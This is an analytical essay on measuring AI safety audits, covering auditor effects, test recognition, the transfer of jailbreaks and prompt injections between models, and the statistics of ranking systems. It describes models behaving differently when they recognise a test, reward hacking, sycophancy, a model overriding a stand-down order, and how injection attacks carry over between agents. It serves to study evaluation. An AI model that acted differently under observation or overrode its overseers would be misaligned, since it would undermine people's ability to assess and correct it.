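| Behaviour | Material | GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | Grok as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Standard | +2.4 | +5.1 |
| Sycophancy | Codebase | −0.9 | +3.7 |
| Sycophancy | Transcripts | +2.4 | +5.2 |
| Reward hacking | Standard | 0.0 | −0.9 |
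| Reward hacking | Codebase | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Reward hacking | Transcripts | −1.3 | −2.1 |

Judging by the published confidence intervals, five of the six sycophancy gaps are too large to be chance, and all five point the same way. The sixth, −0.9, could easily be chance. DeepSeek is therefore probably the more sycophantic model in this kind of test, but a team using only GPT-5.6 Sol with the codebase would have missed this. Only one version of the reward-hacking audit found a gap that is clearly more than chance (−2.1), and its auditor had a description of how to provoke the behaviour.

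### Audits that don't take place

An auditor can also affect the results by refusing to run the tests. When Slater and colleagues tried to use GPT-5.6 Sol to test for harmful compliance, OpenAI's service flagged the requests as a possible cybersecurity risk and refused them. This happened in the standard and transcript conditions but not in the codebase condition, perhaps because with a codebase the auditor could skip the planning step that triggered the safeguard.

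The team had to leave both pairs with GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor out of its analysis of harmful compliance, so those results rest on Grok alone. Grok is a poor substitute for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two auditors' results differed widely on how readily DeepSeek complied in the codebase condition, where both ran. Refusals also affected the choice of judge and targets. The team replaced its first choice of judge, Claude Sonnet 5, because it refused so often, and didn't test GPT-5.6 Sol as a target, partly because the team expected it to refuse.

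An auditor's refusals can bias a score because the missing audits aren't a random sample. Suppose a target fails in 10% of ten mild scenarios and 50% of ten severe ones, for an overall rate of 30%. If the auditor refuses to run eight of the severe scenarios, the expected rate in the remaining 12 is 17%. The target looks almost twice as safe, and readers can't tell why from the percentage alone. Refusals distort a comparison most when the auditor runs the severe scenarios on one target but not on another.

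Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, part of Petri's documentation, advises users to drop or re-run any audit that did not work as intended. Dropping an audit for only one target would mean that the targets were scored on different tests. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, handled judges' refusals more carefully. If a judge refused to score a scenario under one auditing method, they removed that scenario from every method they were comparing on that target. A team comparing targets would have to remove it for every target. This makes the comparison fair but limits it to scenarios that no judge refused to score, which are likely to be the milder ones. The audit report should therefore also give the number of refusals in each category.

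### Targets that recognise a test

The test setting can also change a score by giving itself away. Let *r* be the share of audits that a target recognises as tests, *u* its failure rate when it takes the situation for real, and *v* its failure rate when it recognises a test. The audit should then measure, on average,

expected rate = (1 − *r*)·*u* + *r*·*v*

Suppose two models both fail 30% of the time when they treat a situation as real and 10% of the time when they recognise it as a test. If one recognises 10% of the audits as tests and the other 60%, their expected failure rates are 28% and 18%. The second model appears safer by 10 points, although the two would behave identically in use. If both recognised the same share, their failure rates would still be too low, but the comparison between them would be right.

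The error can also make the more observant model look worse. Slater and colleagues suggest that a target may treat an obviously artificial task as one where shortcuts are acceptable.

Models differ in how often they notice that they are being tested. In tests with Petri 2.0, Anthropic found that Gemini 3 Pro mentioned being tested more often than its predecessor but much less often than recent Claude models. When Petri launched, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the strongest safety results. It added that Sonnet 4.5's scores in extreme scenarios, such as those about self-preservation, were probably slight underestimates because the model was aware of being tested.

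Testers can't simply correct for this, because they can't observe *r* directly. Counting a model's statements that it is in a test gives only a minimum for *r*, and the count depends on how much of the model's reasoning its developer reveals. In the study by Ahlqvist and colleagues, the judges could always read Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning, but for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash they sometimes had neither the reasoning nor a summary. A low count for those two models may therefore be partly due to hidden reasoning.

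Another measure is the realism win rate, which is how often a model shown an audit transcript beside one from real use picks the audit as more realistic. A rate of 50% would mean that the model can't tell them apart. The side-by-side comparison probably overstates how often the model would recognize a test without being asked. The rate also depends on which features each model treats as signs of a test. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of real conversations, it tended to pick out the harmful ones as tests, and Gemini 3 Pro did so less.

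Sonnet 4.5 might therefore also suspect a test when a real user asks for something harmful, which would make its behaviour in audits less misleading. But when Kissane's team gave Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 real harmful requests, the models mentioned a possible test only about 1% of the time.

Making audits more realistic reduces targets' recognition that they are being tested, but has limits. Anthropic rewrote Petri's scenarios and added a filter that sends unrealistic auditor actions back for revision. Together these changes reduced stated recognition among Claude models by a median of 47%, while rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most targets. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but Anthropic's reading of the transcripts suggests this was because the opportunities to misbehave had become so inconspicuous that some targets missed them.

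Sometimes the scenario itself reveals that a conversation is an audit. Kissane's real materials raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in reward-hacking audits, but left it near zero in a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown. Rewriting that scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials brought it only to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* similarly finds that an audit's storyline and harmful subject can make it recognizable even when each message looks natural.

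### Four models under more realistic audits

In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues tested how making an audit more realistic affects its findings. They used 149 of Petri 2.0's 181 scenarios, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and four models as targets. In the more realistic version, the auditor drafted four possible actions at every turn. A separate copy of the target criticised anything in each draft that looked like a test, and the auditor revised the drafts. After two rounds of this, the copy chose the most realistic draft. Two judges then scored each transcript on Petri's "concerning" dimension, a general measure of misbehaviour.

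| Target | Realism win rate, standard audit | Realism win rate, more realistic audit | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

Making the audit more realistic changed the scores enough to affect a comparison between models. On a random subset of about 50 scenarios, the standard audit gave Sonnet 4.6 a concerning score of 0.23 and GPT-5.5 a score of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. The more realistic audit raised Sonnet's score to 0.35, while GPT-5.5's score fell by about 0.05 across the full set. GPT-5.5 therefore went from nearly tied with Sonnet to scoring very roughly 0.15 lower.

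Less recognition of being tested can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 had hardly ever mentioned being tested even in the standard audits. The audits also became longer and subtler for all three models that the team analysed in detail, with less pressure on the target and a slower approach to anything harmful.

That removed the situations in which GPT-5.5 tended to misbehave. In one scenario, the target monitors emissions at a power station and can alert the regulator. In the standard audit, GPT-5.5 found falsified readings, alerted the regulator and later overrode an order to stand down. In the more realistic version, nobody gave that order, a manager could still be reached, and GPT-5.5 raised a single alert through the approved channel. Sonnet 4.6 did worse in the more realistic audit. It refused blunt requests but often went along when the harmful part was introduced gradually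 within routine work. The number of its transcripts with a high score for this kind of behaviour rose from 4 to 19.

The two versions therefore measure partly different things, and neither gives the only correct score. The more realistic version is probably the better guide to ordinary use, but a buyer worried about how a model acts in a crisis may still want the standard version.

The method is flawed as a way of ranking models because the critic was always a copy of the target, so each target helped shape its own test. A fair ranking would use the same critic for every target. GPT-5.5's criticism often steered the auditor away from the scenario's purpose, and the score for keeping to that purpose fell from 0.88 to 0.73, a much larger drop than for the other targets. This drift doesn't seem to explain the fall in concerning behaviour, which was about the same size in scenarios where the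 audit had kept to the purpose.

### What to fix and what to vary

Petri's developers can reply that none of this is a defect in a tool for finding problems. A team looking for reward hacking in Grok would want the auditor that elicited a score of 9.1 and would learn little from the one that elicited 1.6. Once a transcript shows a real failure, it hardly matters which auditor produced it, and each new auditor is another chance to find failures. On this view, only a ranking needs a fixed auditor. Gautam and colleagues largely agree, describing discovery and scoring as complementary uses with different requirements.

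Ahlqvist's team found a similar division when it used extra computing power differently, on audits of up to 235 turns in which the auditor could go back and try again. The worst of these attempts showed more concerning behaviour than the more realistic audits, but looked far less like real use. An auditor's search can also be tested against known answers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours that the models don't admit to, and used them to study which tools help an auditor most.

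The reply is right about discovery, but fixing one auditor isn't enough for a ranking. Slater's results would have supported different conclusions about sycophancy depending on which auditor and material a team had fixed. A better design fixes a set of auditors and runs every target with all of them. Anthropic did this for Petri 2.0, with two auditors and three judges for each target. The same approach works for the other parts of the audit:

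| Part of the audit | Keep the same for every target | Vary on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Model versions, instructions, reasoning effort and turn limit | Use at least two auditors from different developers |
| Background material | The exact files and text, including any description of the behaviour | Run audits with and without it |
| Realism | The filter or critic | Include plain and more realistic versions |
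| Scenarios | The list that remains after refusals and failed audits | Write several versions for each behaviour |
| Judging | The judges and rubric | Use more than one judge |

The team should then report the gap between two targets for each combination, as well as the average gap. If the same target does worse in every combination, the ranking doesn't depend on a particular setup. If the order reverses by more than chance would explain, the team should say which target did worse under which conditions, because an overall ranking would depend on how many audits of each kind the team happened to run.

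Varying everything at once takes many audits. Two auditors, with and without background material, at two levels of realism, already require eight times as many as a single setup. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors in a pilot study. Varying the other choices on a few pilot scenarios could also show which ones change the gap between targets, so that the full audit varies only those.

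## Whether a failure in one model predicts failure in another

If the museum replaces its chatbot, or the supplier updates the model behind it, the audit report describes a system that visitors no longer use. How much of the report still applies depends on what the museum wants to know. It may want to know whether the attacks that worked on the old chatbot also work on the new one, whether the auditors' search method would still find failures, or whether the new chatbot is weak in the same categories. The answers can differ, since a new model might resist every old attack but fail as often as the old model did when tested with new attacks, and in a different category.

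### Reading a transfer matrix

Researchers usually use a transfer matrix to report how well attacks carry over between models. Each row contains the attacks that worked on one model, each column is a model the researchers tried them on, and each cell gives the share that succeeded.

Suppose the museum's team tries the same 100 attacks on both chatbots. Fifty work on the old one, ten on the new one and eight on both. The team then re-runs each chatbot's successful attacks on that same chatbot:

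| Attacks that had worked on | Success on the old chatbot | Success on the new chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot (50 attacks) | 80% (re-run) | 16% |
| New chatbot (10 attacks) | 80% | 70% (re-run) |

Eight attacks broke both the old chatbot and the new one. They make up 80% of the 10 attacks that broke the new chatbot but 16% of the 50 that broke the old one, so the transfer rate is much higher from new to old than from old to new. If few attacks break a model, those few will tend to have high transfer rates.

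It helps to compare each transfer rate with the success rate of all 100 attacks on the receiving chatbot. That gives 80% against 50% for the old chatbot and 16% against 10% for the new one, a ratio of 1.6 both times. When two models A and B face the same attacks, this ratio is always the same in both directions:

lift = P(both fail) / [P(A fails) × P(B fails)]

A lift of 1 means that an attack's success on one model is no guide to its success on the other.

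The re-runs matter because the team chose attacks that had worked once, and some will have worked by luck. In an extreme case, 1,000 attempts with a 2% chance each would produce about 20 successful attacks, each with only a 2% chance of working again on the same model. We could then learn nothing about a different model from a low transfer rate. The right baseline for the 16% in the museum's matrix is the 80% of attacks that worked again on the old chatbot, not 100%.

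An attack can also fail to transfer because the receiving model is too weak to follow it. *JailMeter* (2026), which re-tested 11 jailbreaks on 12 models, found that smaller models sometimes had lower success rates because their responses were incoherent or off-target.

All these figures come from replaying attacks, which means sending them again unchanged. A real attacker would probably adapt them. If the team revised each failed attack up to ten times based on the new chatbot's answers, the success rate might rise from 16% to 60%. Both rates would be correct, because the first measures how often known attacks still work and the second measures how often someone who starts from them can succeed. *Heads of Security* (2026) says of its own replay tests that low transfer rates don't establish robustness to attacks adapted to the target.

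### The same 630 attacks on six models

The arithmetic explains much of the matrix that Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) published in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. They tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page. They ran 630 combinations of task and hidden instruction on each of six models and counted an attack as successful when the agent clicked a planted button or link.

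Of the attacks that worked on GPT-5, 88.8% also worked on DeepSeek-R1, while 26.0% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 also worked on GPT-5. The percentages differ because GPT-5 failed 80 times and DeepSeek-R1 failed 273 times, with about 71 failures shared. The lift is about 2 in both directions, meaning that an attack that worked on one model was about twice as likely as the average attack to work on the other.

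Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop attacks on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. The overlap supports this conclusion for these models, but it doesn't show that attacks transfer better because the agent they were developed on is robust. Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest attack success rate, 17%, and attacks that worked on it transferred to the other models at 57% to 78%. But it completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks, so it may have avoided many attacks because it was a poor agent.

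### The prompt-injection competition

The largest public test of transfer comes from a competition run by Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and hid this from the user in its final response.

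The team sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and replayed them on the 13 models and two others. (Models that can't process images skipped the scenarios that needed them.) Attacks found on robust models did much better than attacks found on weak ones:

| Model on which participants found the attacks | Attacks | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
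| Claude Opus 4.5 (most robust) | 44 | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12% to 69% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Part of this pattern follows from how easy each target is to break. The whole pool of attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL and 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, so almost any set of attacks will look more effective on Qwen. But the 44 Opus attacks succeeded at least 44% of the time on every other model, including harder targets such as Gemini 3 Pro, where the whole pool succeeded 16% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

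Another explanation is that participants had already practised on the weaker models. They could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which the team acknowledges may inflate the transfer rates. If someone refined an attack on several weaker models before it worked on Opus, its later success on those models is little evidence that a failure in Opus predicts failures in them. The 44 attacks are also a small sample and probably not independent of one another, since Opus failed in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of all activity.

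The team also replayed each attack on its original model, which provides the baseline that the museum's matrix needed. Many attacks failed the second time, though at least half of those on the Claude and GPT models worked again. If the figure for Opus was close to half, some of the other models were easier to break with these attacks than Opus was.

The re-runs also affect Opus's 2.5% success rate, which represents about 67 successes. At least 22 must have come from its own 44 attacks, so attacks found on other models succeeded on Opus at most 1.7% of the time. FAR.AI's leaderboard showed a similar gap between robust and weak models.

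Each attack had only one run per model, so individual results are unreliable. The averages over hundreds of attacks are much steadier.

### The payment-agent study

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, September 2026) seems to point the other way. Uchibeke took 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people tried to make an AI banking agent send them money, and replayed them against 14 models from eight developers. At the contest's three middle levels, the agent was allowed to pay only recipients on an approved list, and an attack succeeded if money went to anyone else. Software checked this in the payment records, so the result didn't depend on a judge.

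Of the 2,809 attacks at those levels, none defeated more than five of the 14 models. When Uchibeke sent only the attacker's final message, ten attacks defeated one model each and the rest defeated none. Sending the attacker's full series of messages gave these results:

| Models defeated | Attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 2,736 |
| One | 33 |
| Two | 28 |
| Three | 8 |
| Four | 3 |
| Five | 1 |

Uchibeke calls this limited transfer, and the absolute rate is low, but an attack that had defeated one model was about 27 times as likely as an average attack to defeat another. The 73 successful attacks succeeded 130 times in total. Checking each of those successes against the other 13 models gives 1,690 opportunities for transfer, and the attack worked in 160 of them, or about 9.5%. The success rate for all attacks in this form was about 0.35%.

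Most of that lift probably comes from one technique. Attempts that used it came from only eight contest sessions but produced 111 of the 130 successes. It worked on only seven of the 14 models.

The study ran each attack once per model, and a planned check with repeated runs is missing, so there is no same-model baseline. Some apparent failures to transfer may therefore be due to chance. Uchibeke also founded the company that makes the payment safeguard tested in the study. This conflict of interest matters less for the transfer counts, because they come from runs without the safeguard and readers can recalculate them from the published data.

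### Why the two studies differ

Dziemian's team replayed only attacks that had already worked on some model, while Uchibeke replayed every usable attempt, most of which had defeated no model. The 73 that defeated at least one are a fairer comparison with the competition's 2,679 attacks. Even those 73 transferred only about 9.5% of the time, so the difference in selection doesn't fully explain the gap in transfer rates.

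Uchibeke also tested different targets, mostly newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. At the middle levels without the safeguard, unapproved payments occurred in only 0.2% of tests. This resembles the competition's results for its most robust target, Opus 4.5, to which attacks seldom transferred. Attacks found on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 succeeded against it only 1% to 5% of the time.

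The banking task may also have made transfer harder. An attack is probably easier for a model to resist when it contradicts a clear rule, and the banking agent had an explicit list to check each recipient against. The competition covered many kinds of work, and its harmful actions were close to what the agent was already doing, such as marking an important email as read while sorting a user's inbox.

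Whether failures appear to transfer between models can depend on how success is defined. At one level of the payment contest, 809 of 1,293 attack messages (62.6%) led all 14 models to request a payment, but every one of those payments went to the approved recipient, as the rules allowed. Counting the requests as failures would suggest almost universal transfer. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* found a similar problem with jailbreaks, discussed below. Neither the competition nor the payment study varied these factors one at a time, so their results can't show how much each contributes.

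### Models from the same family

Similarity between models helps predict transfer. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight models in pairs and found that jailbreaks transferred more often between models that represent information internally in similar ways. Stronger jailbreaks also transferred more.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that attacks transferred far better within a model family than outside it. Two kinds of attack optimised on the small model Qwen3-4B succeeded on that model 61% and 48% of the time. They succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen3 models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

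However, attacks don't always transfer well between models that share a name. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested four generations of Google's Gemma models and found that only 1.4% to 7.9% of successful attacks transferred between generations. Counting every response that wasn't a refusal as a success would have overstated transfer by a factor of 6 to 16. The Qwen models were different sizes from one generation, which may explain why attacks transferred better between them.

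Nor does a different developer guarantee protection. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports high transfer rates from an open-weight model to leading closed models from other families.

### Reusing the search instead of the attack

An auditor can also carry over the method for finding attacks. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, tested this in April 2026 with a program that learns which combinations of harmful request and tactic tend to succeed. Another model then writes a new attack from each combination. The team trained the program on one target for 10,000 trials and tested it on another for 5,000, without further training. For the version that concentrated most on what had already worked, the success rates were:

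| Trained on | Tested on | Random combinations | Program trained on the other model | Program trained on the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 25.4% | 45.0% |

Zymet and colleagues say that the transferred program retained 98% of the success rate when moved to Mistral and 56% when moved to Llama. Those percentages include successes that random combinations would also have achieved. Counting only the improvement over random combinations, the program retained about 96% when moved to Mistral and 46% when moved to Llama.

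Even these figures are probably too high, because the rates in the last column cover the whole training run, including early trials when the program had learned little, while the transferred program had finished training before the test. A more exploratory version did better on Llama after training on Mistral (18.4%) than when it trained on Llama itself (15.5%). The transferred program's head start is a more likely explanation than Mistral being better preparation for attacking Llama. The transferred program still clearly beat random combinations in both directions, so some of what it learned applied to both models.

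*Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that a model trained to carry out prompt injections on one leading system also succeeded on others without retraining. This suggests auditors needn't build a new attacker for every target, though they would still need to test the old one on each new target before relying on it. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that their search found 47 weaknesses, while human experts found 12 with the same number of queries. The main results come from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, and the team used other models only to check for similar trends, so the roughly fourfold advantage may not hold on other models.

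### Whether the weak categories stay the same

Category profiles can change even between versions of the same product. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the five-judge study described earlier, tested three Claude models with the same 7,826 harmful requests and two kinds of attack. The overall success rates were 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for its successor, Fable 5.1.

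Opus 4.8 was weakest on child safety (10.8%) and cybersecurity (9.2%). Fable 5.1 did worst on crime, social harms and advice that affects people's decisions. Fable 5 was the most robust overall but the worst of the three on misinformation. A museum that had chosen Fable 5 and then accepted the update to Fable 5.1 would have seen the overall failure rate triple and the weak points change.

The increase also varied by kind of attack. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate rose from 5.0% to 8.8% for attacks that searched repeatedly for a weakness, and from 0.4% to 7.6% for single persuasive requests. Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the increase, but it is less likely to explain the whole change in the pattern of rates, since the rate for child safety stayed at about 5%.

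The Gemma study found a similar shift over a longer period. Cybercrime was the main weakness in the first three generations and almost disappeared in the fourth, but attacks meant to elicit misinformation still succeeded 52.8% of the time.

Newer versions aren't reliably safer overall either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine models with their successors on the same 40 scenarios. The misbehaviour rate fell in five pairs and rose in four. The largest rises, 22.8 points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, were too large to attribute to sampling error.

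### After a change of model or version

A deployer that changes models can start by replaying the attacks that worked on the old one. If they all fail on the new model, the deployer has still learned little about other attacks. Uchibeke similarly concludes that changing models would probably stop a known attack but provide no general protection.

In the competition, attacks found on a robust model usually worked on less robust ones, so a deployer switching to a less robust model should assume that the old problems remain until tests show otherwise. Most old attacks should fail on a more robust model, so their failure is weak evidence that the new model is safe.

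Gemini's results in the competition illustrate the difference. The pool of attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The pool included 344 attacks found on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which raised that model's rate. Yet even if all 344 had worked again, the rate for the remaining attacks would have been about 37%, so Gemini 3 Pro does seem more resistant to known attacks. But participants had made 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the contest, so the replay doesn't show how Gemini 3 Pro would have fared if participants had targeted it as heavily.

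The museum's auditors should therefore replay the old attacks several times on both chatbots. They should also adapt the attacks that failed, within a stated limit on attempts, and search for new failures in every category, including those in which the old chatbot had a clean result. Until they do, the museum can use the old category scores to decide where to look first, but not as scores for the new chatbot.

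## Whether category scores can rank systems

An audit divides its prompts among its categories, so each category score is based on far fewer prompts than the overall score. Suppose the museum is choosing between two new chatbots, A and B, and sends each the same 25 requests for a free ticket. A gives one away five times (20%) and B twice (8%). B seems less than half as likely to do so, but 25 requests are too few to show that it is safer.

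If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and *n* is the number of prompts per system, the standard error of the difference is approximately

SE = √{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*n*}

The standard error of the difference here is 9.7 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 19 points, on either side of the observed 12-point difference. It runs from 7 points in A's favour to 31 points in B's.

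Because both candidates received the same requests, the museum may be able to estimate the difference more precisely by comparing them request by request. The margin of error shrinks to about 13 points if A also failed both of the requests that B failed, and is about 20 if they failed entirely different requests. The interval includes zero either way. A reader who has only the two percentages can't make this calculation.

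The museum would need about 130 prompts per candidate to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 20% and 8%. With 25, the chance is about 23%. Small samples also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 25 prompts per candidate, a gap usually has to reach about 20 points to be statistically significant, so any significant result will overstate a true gap of 12 points. Detecting differences in rarer failures takes far larger samples. Kaur's figure is 3,700 prompts per model for a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

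### A hundred and five comparisons

Audit reports often compare more than two systems. Six systems make 15 pairs, so comparing every pair in seven categories takes 105 tests. At the 5% significance level, about 5% of tests produce a false positive when no difference exists. If all six systems were equally safe in every category, the report would still contain about five "significant" differences, and readers could not tell them from real ones.

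The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 105 comparisons, a gap has to exceed about 3.5 standard errors instead of 1.96, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the whole report below 5%. Real differences become harder to detect, so distinguishing a rate of 20% from one of 8% would take about 310 prompts per system in each category, or more than 2,000 per system overall. A team can avoid much of this increase by naming the few comparisons that matter before the audit and correcting only for those.

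Chance also distorts the profile of a single system. If a chatbot fails 12% of the time in each of seven categories and a team tests it with 25 prompts per category, its worst category will show a failure rate of about 21% on average, and its best about 4%. An auditor might well report the worst category as the chatbot's main weakness, although the chatbot is equally weak in all seven. A second audit would probably find a different worst category.

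### The generalisability coefficient

More prompts reduce sampling error, but a ranking can also depend on the conditions of the test. One chatbot may do better with one auditor and another with a different one, however many conversations each auditor holds. The generalisability coefficient expresses how far a set of scores reflects lasting differences between systems. In a simple version,

G = V(systems) / [V(systems) + V(interaction)/*k*]

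V(systems) is the variance of the systems' true average scores. V(interaction) is the variance from random error and from particular conditions favouring particular systems. *k* is the number of conditions averaged in the score. A condition that lowers every system's score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, so its effect isn't included in the formula.

Suppose the systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 4 points (a variance of 16), and each condition shifts individual systems up or down with a standard deviation of 8 points (a variance of 64). A score from one condition then has a G of 16/(16 + 64), or 0.2. Averaging over four conditions raises G to 0.5, and averaging over 16 raises it to 0.8.

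G also indicates how much of a system's lead over the average should remain under a new set of similar conditions. If a system scores 10 points above average, the best guess for its new lead is 2 points if G is 0.2 and 8 points if G is 0.8.

### Six models in four set-ups

Few studies report this coefficient for safety scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports it for a large experiment on whether a model's scores change when developers use a scaffold to build it into an agent. A scaffold is software that, for instance, splits a task into steps or passes it between several copies of the model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that widening a test from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds many more sources of variance.

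Gringras tested six leading models, in the versions available in February 2026, on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusal of harmless requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold has the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and the multi-agent scaffold uses several instances of the model. The map-reduce scaffold splits the question into parts, gives each to a separate "worker" and combines the results. The main study has 60,112 scored evaluations, an average of about 626 for each combination of model, benchmark and set-up. Gringras preregistered the study, publishing the plan before collecting the data, which made it harder to choose an analysis that gives a striking result.

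On average across models and benchmarks, the ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds each lowered the share of safe responses by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe response for every 14 questions.

Part of the reason is that map-reduce changed the questions. Many benchmark questions are multiple-choice, and the scaffold often dropped the answer options when it divided a question among the workers. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 contained option markers before entering the scaffold, but at most five did at any one worker's position. The workers therefore treated the question as open-ended, and the last step had to turn their answers into a choice.

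A follow-up experiment with 4,400 evaluations, on five models and five benchmarks, tested the effect of question format. Asking the same questions without answer options raised the measured safety score by 4.8 points on the bias benchmark and 19.6 points on sycophancy. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test included as a control, it lowered the score by 9.2 points. A program extracted the answers to the multiple-choice questions, while an AI judge scored the open ones, so these differences combine the effects of question format and scoring method. They don't show that removing the options makes a model safer or less safe.

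A change of format can alter a ranking when it doesn't affect every model equally, and here it moved some models' scores in opposite directions. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. With hundreds of evaluations per combination, changes of that size are unlikely to be due to chance. The average over all models and set-ups was 34.5%, close to the 33.8% for direct questions, so reporting only the pooled figure would have hidden both changes.

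The gap between the two models therefore shifted by 35.6 points. With direct questions, the six models' scores ranged from 11% to 49%. Even if Opus had started at 49% and Llama 4 at 11%, the scaffold would have left them nearly level, at about 32% and 30%. Opus would have fallen behind if its lead had been smaller than 35.6 points. A buyer who planned to use map-reduce could have learned very little from a ranking based on direct questions.

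### A coefficient of 0.251

Gringras calculates a G of 0.251 for a composite of the four benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. If G were 0.251, we would expect about a quarter of a model's lead on the composite to remain when conditions change, but the interval is consistent with any share from zero to nearly nine-tenths.

If the simple formula above applies and the four benchmarks are the conditions, a G of 0.251 means a team would need about 48 similar benchmarks to reach 0.8. At the upper end of the interval for G, the existing four would be more than enough, and at the lower end no number would be enough. The 60,112 evaluations probably don't narrow the interval much, because the coefficient depends on differences between systems and there were only six systems.

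Gringras concludes that the result doesn't justify using a single composite score to decide whether to release a model. He also says he hasn't shown that the true coefficient is zero. Both statements are right, so it would be wrong to cite the study as proof that safety rankings are mostly noise.

The study also used benchmarks with fixed questions rather than adversarial audits, so nobody tried to break the models. Its composite combines qualities that needn't go together, since a model that refuses harmless requests may do well on other measures of safety. An audit whose categories all involve resisting attacks might have a higher coefficient. But an improvising auditor adds variation that fixed questions don't, which could lower the coefficient.

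The choice of questions caused a problem even before the analysis. The items that Gringras had preregistered as a test of sycophancy turned out to measure factual recall about AI. He kept them as a control, with 12,000 evaluations, and added a proper sycophancy benchmark in a published amendment to the plan. If he had not noticed, the study would have ranked the models precisely but under the wrong category name.

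He also used Claude Opus 4.6 as the main tool for building the test software, although Opus was one of the models tested. Scoring was automated and blinded, and the finding about map-reduce held when he excluded Opus. He has released the code and asks for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using a different model. That replication would be most useful if it tested more models, because the small number tested so far probably accounts for much of the uncertainty in G.

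### Borealis and Gemma

A ranking can depend on the category and also on whether the buyer cares about typical or severe failures. Gautam and colleagues used SimpleAudit to compare Borealis, a family of Norwegian language models, with Google's Gemma 3 at four sizes, as a public agency might do before buying a model. Borealis had the better overall score at most sizes, but in the language category it had more critical failures than Gemma at three of the four.

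The team concluded that which model is safer depends on the category of scenario and the measure of risk. An agency that wants good average behaviour would lean towards Borealis. An agency might prefer Gemma if it expects a single severe failure to cause a scandal and its users will mostly raise problems like those in the language category.

The overall result is better supported than the language result. The gaps behind the team's comparison were mostly 5 to 20 points, and ten runs per model can detect a difference of about 4. The language result is based on fewer scenarios and rarer events. Borealis having more critical failures at three of the four sizes is weak evidence by itself, because this would happen at three or more sizes about 31% of the time even if the two families were equally prone to such failures, assuming that the sizes are independent and there are no ties. An agency would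 need to know the number of critical failures at each size, and how much it varied between runs, before choosing Gemma for this reason.

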